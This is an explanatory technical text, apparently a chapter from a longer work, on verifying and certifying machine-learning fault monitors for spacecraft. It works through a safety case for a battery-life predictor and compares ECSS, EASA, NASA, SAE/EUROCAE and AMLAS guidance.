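Engineers could try to prove that an error of up to 1 °C in any temperature reading changes an RUL estimate by at most ten cycles. Such a proof usually covers only inputs close to particular examples and has to be repeated for other examples. Engineers could also prove that the estimated damage never falls when a particular wear measurement rises.

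Engineers cannot prove that an RUL estimate is correct, because no formula defines how long a real bearing will last. Proving that the estimate is stable does not show that it is accurate, since a network that always predicts 100 cycles would pass any test of stability. Engineers also cannot prove that a detector will find every new fault unless they can describe the telemetry those faults would produce. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds after retraining or a bit flip. If it assumes exact arithmetic, it may not hold for the flight computer's rounded calculations.

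### Trial operation

Once the spacecraft is flying, engineers can run the software on live telemetry without letting it control anything. The software records what it would have done, and engineers compare this with what the operators decided. Operators should write down their judgement before they see the software's, since a person who has seen an alarm may look for reasons to agree with it.

Disagreements between the software and the operators need the most attention. An alarm from the software alone may be false or may point to a fault the operators missed. If only the operators notice a problem, the software has probably missed it. Faults that both overlook don't appear in the comparison until they cause visible damage, so engineers should review the record after every failure.

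A trial can measure false alarms much sooner than missed faults, but it can still take years. If false alarms are independent and none occurs in T years, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/T per year. Showing that the rate is below one a year therefore takes three years without a false alarm. Livingstone 2 raised two false alarms in 143 days, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one to 16 a year. Thirty identical satellites would collect three years of combined experience in about 37 days, but all in the same season, so the trial could miss false alarms that occur only during long eclipses.

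A trial in which the software cannot act on its decisions also leaves out the effects of those decisions. If the software would have switched off a heater on Monday, Tuesday's telemetry still comes from a spacecraft whose heater stayed on, so engineers cannot see how the software would have handled the colder spacecraft. They can examine such cases in a simulator, but eventually they have to let the software act, which they can do in stages.

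| Stage | What the software may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Record its decisions | Few false alarms over a full cycle of seasons, and no miss of a fault that operators found |
| Advice | Send alarms to operators | Operators find most alarms worth investigating |
| Action with a veto | Act after a delay unless operators cancel | Operators rarely cancel, and actions have the expected effect |
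| Limited independent action | Use a few reversible commands without approval | Recovery works in flight as it did in fault injection |

A veto requires contact with the ground, so a deep-space mission may have to skip the veto stage for fast faults. It can instead begin with commands that would do little harm if wrong, issued while engineers are in contact and can reverse them. Because faults will be rare at every stage, engineers may have to inject harmless ones, such as a false reading from a spare sensor, to check that the response works.

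A model that engineers retrain during the mission should go through another silent trial alongside the version it is meant to replace. The older version's good record is not evidence that the new one is reliable, and leaving the older version in control during the trial keeps the spacecraft protected.

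## Safety arguments and standards

A test result describes only what happened in the test. Before engineers rely on it to let software control a spacecraft, they have to argue that flight will be similar enough to the test and that any mistakes the software makes will do limited harm. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

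### A safety case for a battery-life predictor

Take an imaginary probe that orbits another planet and loses contact with Earth for up to three weeks when the Sun is in the way. On every orbit, it spends 36 minutes in shadow and runs on a lithium-ion battery. It draws 500 watts, so each pass through the shadow uses 300 watt-hours (Wh). The battery held 1,000 Wh when new, but its capacity C falls with age. Operators want at least 40% of the charge left after each pass, as a reserve for faults. The share left is

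1 − 300/C

so the battery no longer does its job once C falls below 500 Wh. Switching off the camera reduces the load to 400 watts and the energy per pass to 240 Wh, which makes the battery usable down to 400 Wh.

A learned model predicts once a day how long the battery has until it reaches 500 Wh. If the lower end of the prediction interval is under 30 days, the model may switch off the camera, which then stays off until operators turn it back on. The model is not allowed to control the heaters, the radio or the computer. The safety case must support the claim that the probe is acceptably safe when the model has this authority and nobody on Earth can intervene. This claim depends on three narrower claims.

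| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A needless response does little harm | Tests in which the camera switches off and on again | The probe does not need the camera for navigation |
| The predictor warns at least 30 days ahead | Timely warnings for all 60 test batteries | The flight battery ages in the same ways as the test batteries |
| A missed warning does not endanger the probe | Injected faults in which a separate voltage rule switches off the camera | The voltage sensor works, and capacity falls slowly enough |

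The evidence applies only within the operating limits. Here, these might be a battery temperature of 10 to 30 °C, one charge and discharge per orbit, and the exact model version that engineers tested. Outside these limits, the predictor is still allowed to report a forecast but not to act on it.

Engineers can find the hazards with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a component can fail and traces each one to its effect on the whole system. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which space agencies and industry agree on common standards, recommends at least this analysis for learned components in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). The handbook's list of failures includes a function that does not run, runs wrongly or runs at the wrong time, and inputs that are missing, incorrect or out of range. The probe loses up to three weeks of images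 if the predictor's forecast is too short, and could lose its battery reserve and eventually the mission if the forecast is too long. A drifting current sensor could cause either error.

The analysis also determines how strictly engineers must develop each piece of software. ECSS uses four categories, from A (the most critical) to D. Software belongs in category B if its failure could cause the loss of the mission and nothing compensates for that failure. With a suitable backup, it drops to C, but if the backup is also software, the backup goes into B. The simple voltage rule in the example would therefore have to meet stricter requirements than the complicated predictor. This makes sense because the probe depends on the rule when the predictor is wrong.

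The evidence for timely warnings has two weaknesses. Sixty successes are compatible with a miss rate of 4.9%, by the formula for perfect test results. The batteries also aged in a laboratory, and ECSS warns that laboratory data may not represent conditions in space. Engineers have established methods for the tests, and ECSS's *Active Handbooks* include a 2015 handbook on testing lithium-ion batteries.

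Finally, the safety case needs to state when the predictor loses its authority. Suppose software on the probe also measures the battery's capacity every day. The predictor loses its authority if this measurement differs from the forecast by more than 30 Wh on three days in a row, if an input leaves the operating limits, or if anything changes the model's weights. Only operators can restore it. The voltage rule keeps running while the predictor has no authority.

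### When the battery ages in a new way

In the laboratory tests, the batteries lost about 10 Wh of capacity a month. The flight battery is at 600 Wh when contact ends, so the predictor predicts that it will take another ten months to fall to its end-of-life limit of 500 Wh. On the same day, a type of damage that did not occur in the tests begins to reduce the battery's capacity by 50 Wh a week, so it will reach the limit in two weeks.

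All the test results are still true, and the software runs as designed. But the results don't justify conclusions about the flight battery, because it does not age in the same ways as the test batteries. More tests of the familiar kind of ageing would not have fixed this problem.

The gap between measured and predicted capacity grows by almost 7 Wh a day. It passes 30 Wh on day 5, so the predictor loses its authority on day 7, when the battery is at 550 Wh. Removing that authority does not by itself make the probe safer, because the right response is to switch off the camera and the predictor can no longer do so.

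The voltage rule turns the camera off instead. Suppose it does so when the voltage at the end of a pass corresponds to less than 43% charge, which happens after about ten days. When contact returns after three weeks, the battery's capacity has fallen to 450 Wh. With the camera off, the battery is still 47% charged after each pass, compared with 33% if the camera had stayed on. The rule works because it does not depend on any forecast of ageing. Damage often also raises a battery's internal resistance, which lowers the voltage under load and would tend to trigger the rule early.

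However, the rule works only if the battery loses capacity slowly enough. Starting from 600 Wh, the battery can lose at most 200 Wh in three weeks, or about 67 Wh a week, before the reserve is too small even with the camera off. If the damage removes capacity faster than that, the probe needs a stronger response, such as safe mode. The safety case should state this figure, since "capacity falls slowly enough" can't be checked without it.

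### Binding rules, standards and advice

No law prescribes how to write this safety case for a spacecraft. Space agencies and companies mostly choose technical standards and make them binding through contracts. The ECSS handbook is only advice. Its first issue, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, dates from 15 November 2024 and is still on ECSS's list of active *Space engineering* handbooks. It covers software in categories B, C and D but excludes category A.

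Firmer requirements may follow. The chart of standards in ECSS (2025) marks ECSS-E-ST-40-02C as new. This standard covers the engineering, verification and validation of machine learning software. ESA has also run a project on verifying machine learning software, which included anomaly detection in satellite telemetry, and describes the project as a step towards extending the handbook.

NASA-STD-7009 is a NASA technical standard for models and simulations, currently in revision B (2024). Projects must follow it when NASA makes it a requirement. Engineers use it to rate how much decision-makers can trust a result, based on factors such as validation, the origin of the data and the robustness of the result. It suits the simulations that produce much of the evidence in a case like the one above, although it was not written for machine learning. A good rating for a battery simulator would not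 show that the predictor works in flight.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft under binding EU regulations, but its guidance on machine learning is not binding. The second issue of EASA's concept paper covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications, in which the software assists people or works with them. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA published this issue on 6 March 2024 and plans a third as part of its 2024 to 2027 work. The battery predictor acts without anyone to consult, so it is closer to Level 3, which covers more autonomous software.

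EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into formal specifications. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA says the specifications respond to requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposed specifications are not yet in force, and neither they nor the guidance apply to probes orbiting other planets.

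The aviation industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, through a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee presented a draft to the US aviation regulator in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard would be a recommended practice that manufacturers could use to show compliance if regulators accept it.

The publication date has slipped repeatedly. The ECSS handbook still gives 2023 as the planned date, and the committee's presentation gives June 2026. The first ballot at SAE International alone produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

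The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as advice for any industry. Of these documents, it comes closest to step-by-step instructions for building a safety case. Developers work through six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to deploying the component, and each stage has a template for the argument and a list of the evidence it needs.

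### How the documents compare

The table summarises what each document expects of developers.

| Document | Operating limits | Data quality | Monitoring in use | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS handbook | Define the intended conditions and check that the data cover them | Check accuracy, origin and age, and keep the test data separate | Log inputs, outputs and closeness to safety limits | Retrain on the ground and compare the new version with the old |
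| EASA guidance | Declare an operational domain | Control collection, selection, labelling and representativeness | Monitor performance | Keep versions under configuration control |
| SAE International and EUROCAE draft | Set requirements for the whole system and accept only limited criticality | Set data requirements for the whole system | Follow the existing standards for the whole system | Allow no learning in service |
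| NASA-STD-7009 | State the limits and mark results from outside them | Document where data came from | Record how the model has performed in past use | Control versions of the model |
| AMLAS | Describe the operating environment and derive safety requirements | Justify relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | Detect and tolerate wrong outputs | Repeat the affected stages |

ECSS and EASA agree most on operating limits and data. Both use the term "operational design domain" for the set of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work. For a battery predictor, these would include temperature and depth of discharge. Developers would then check that the training and test data cover the whole range of conditions, including the extremes.

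In practice, these ranges are hard to derive from a mission description. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving only limited guidance on this step and proposes a method for it.

Operating limits also cannot exclude a change that does not appear in the inputs. In the example, the battery's temperature and cycles stay within their limits on the day the new damage begins, and the probe has no sensor to identify which ageing mechanism is active. The daily comparison of forecast and measured capacity is therefore needed in addition to the limits.

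ECSS points out that onboard storage and transmission to the ground are expensive, so developers should choose early which values to log for monitoring. It also recommends keeping the original model and earlier stable versions so engineers can investigate suspicious outputs. A useful daily log for the predictor would need only the forecast, its interval, the measured capacity and a few input values.

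### Approving a changed model

None of the five documents provides a way to approve a model that retrains itself in service. SAE International and EUROCAE explicitly exclude such models and limit their first edition to supervised models trained before deployment. AMLAS is also written for models trained offline. EASA requires configuration control, so engineers must know exactly which version is in use, which is difficult if the model keeps changing. NASA-STD-7009 has no procedure for learning in service.

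The ECSS handbook is slightly less clear. It leaves onboard training out of scope and recommends sending data to Earth and retraining there, but it also advises developers of continuously retrained software to consider what restrictions would keep the model's performance in a safe state. The handbook thus acknowledges that developers may build such systems, but it does not explain how to show that they are safe.

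ECSS gives good reasons for retraining on the ground. Training needs special computing equipment, and engineers would have to transfer large amounts of data to check that a new version was not worse than the old one. Software that both acts and learns may also favour actions that improve its own predictions over actions that help the mission. A battery predictor could have a related problem even without that preference. After it switched off the camera, its new data would come only from a lightly loaded battery, and retraining on those data could make it less accurate at full load.

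Suppose instead that engineers retrain the predictor on the ground with two years of flight data. The analysis of needless responses remains valid because the new version can still issue only the same single command. The evidence for the voltage rule also remains valid if the rule has not changed. The old weights produced the 60 timely warnings, so engineers have to repeat that test with the new ones. If they have looked at the test results while adjusting the new model, they need different test batteries, because ECSS advises using the test data only once, to evaluate the best candidate.

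The two years of flight data come from a battery that has not failed, so the update does not justify giving the predictor more authority.

ECSS describes three ways to introduce a new version of a model, all borrowed from ordinary software. The new version can run alongside the old one in a silent trial, where its output is not used, take over a small and growing share of cases, or handle only the types of input on which it does better. Only the silent trial clearly suits a probe with one battery, because there are no separate cases to divide between the versions. Until the battery nears the end of its life, the trial will mostly show whether the two versions disagree, not which is right.

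### Is process evidence enough?

Engineers disagree about what can justify trust in a learned monitor. Some think a disciplined development process and limits on the monitor's authority are enough. The strongest institutional support for this view comes from the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. Under its standard, developers would set requirements, control the data and produce more evidence for more critical functions. The standard allows learned components only up to design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels from A to E, and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems, so a manufacturer whose safety assessment calls for a higher level cannot use it. The committee argues that this limit and the ban on learning in service guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

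Experience with ordinary software partly supports this view. Aviation rules can require that a catastrophic failure be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. At a constant failure rate, showing this by testing would take about three billion hours (some 340,000 years) without a failure. Nobody tests flight software for that long, and regulators accept it because developers trace each requirement to the code and check every step. The committee wants similar discipline for machine learning and treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or not.

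The comparison is weakest where learned software differs from conventional software. The committee acknowledges that people cannot directly understand the complex design of a learned model or trace it to the functions it should perform. An inspector can check that developers collected the battery data properly, but can't find the weights that implement "warn 30 days before the end of life". Process evidence therefore protects well against careless work, such as mixing training and test data, but much less against a type of ageing that careful developers did not know about.

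Most trained models with fixed weights always give the same output for the same input, as the ECSS handbook points out, although EUROCAE describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic. This difficulty is therefore not due to random behaviour. The battery predictor would make the same wrong forecast every time, and repeating the test would not reveal the error unless the test included the new damage.

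Some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees to fill this gap. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, which develops neural networks for aircraft, investigated performance guarantees in a joint project. Such guarantees usually assume that future data come from the same source as the training data, an assumption that fails in the battery example. They can also be too weak to use, as Le and Nguyen's theorem was for 100 turbofan engines.

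The opposing view is that claims about rare failures need support from outside the learned model. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish extremely low failure rates even for ordinary software. For learned components, the ECSS handbook advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It recommends a "safety cage", a set of simple rules, physical models or separate hardware that blocks or replaces dangerous outputs.

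One example in the handbook is a spacecraft that uses image recognition to measure its distance from another craft. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking motion, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the image-based estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can ignore the image recognition or move away to avoid a collision. The cage works well here because the motion of two spacecraft follows known physics.

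A cage that checks only the predictor's output would not have saved the probe, because ten months is a plausible forecast for a battery and no simple limit would reject it. The voltage rule works because it checks the battery instead of the forecast. A physical model of ageing would help less if it assumed the same slow wear as the training data, since it would then support the same wrong forecast. An independent backup has to avoid relying on the doubtful assumption as well as on the learned software.

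Engineers also need evidence that the cage and the model fail independently. Butler and Finelli warned against simply assuming this for separate versions of a program. For more critical applications, the handbook advises running the cage and the model on hardware that shares as little power, memory and data as possible.

Some tasks may have no simple backup. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that aviation is turning to machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot easily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. A rule that reliably checks such a system might be as hard to write as the system itself. ECSS considers the cage necessary for now and expects that better methods, including formal verification, will eventually let developers remove it. This seems optimistic for health predictions,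 because nobody can specify in advance what an unknown fault will look like.

ECSS and the aviation committee both ask for a careful development process and limit the harm a model can do. They differ on whether evidence about the process is enough on its own when an error would be serious but not catastrophic. For the battery predictor, process evidence is enough to justify advice to operators, and probably enough to justify a reversible command that would lose three weeks of images. It is not enough to justify relying on the predictor to save the probe. Because the probe has only one battery, which nobody can inspect, and few failures have been recorded, protecting it requires a backup that works without the forecast.
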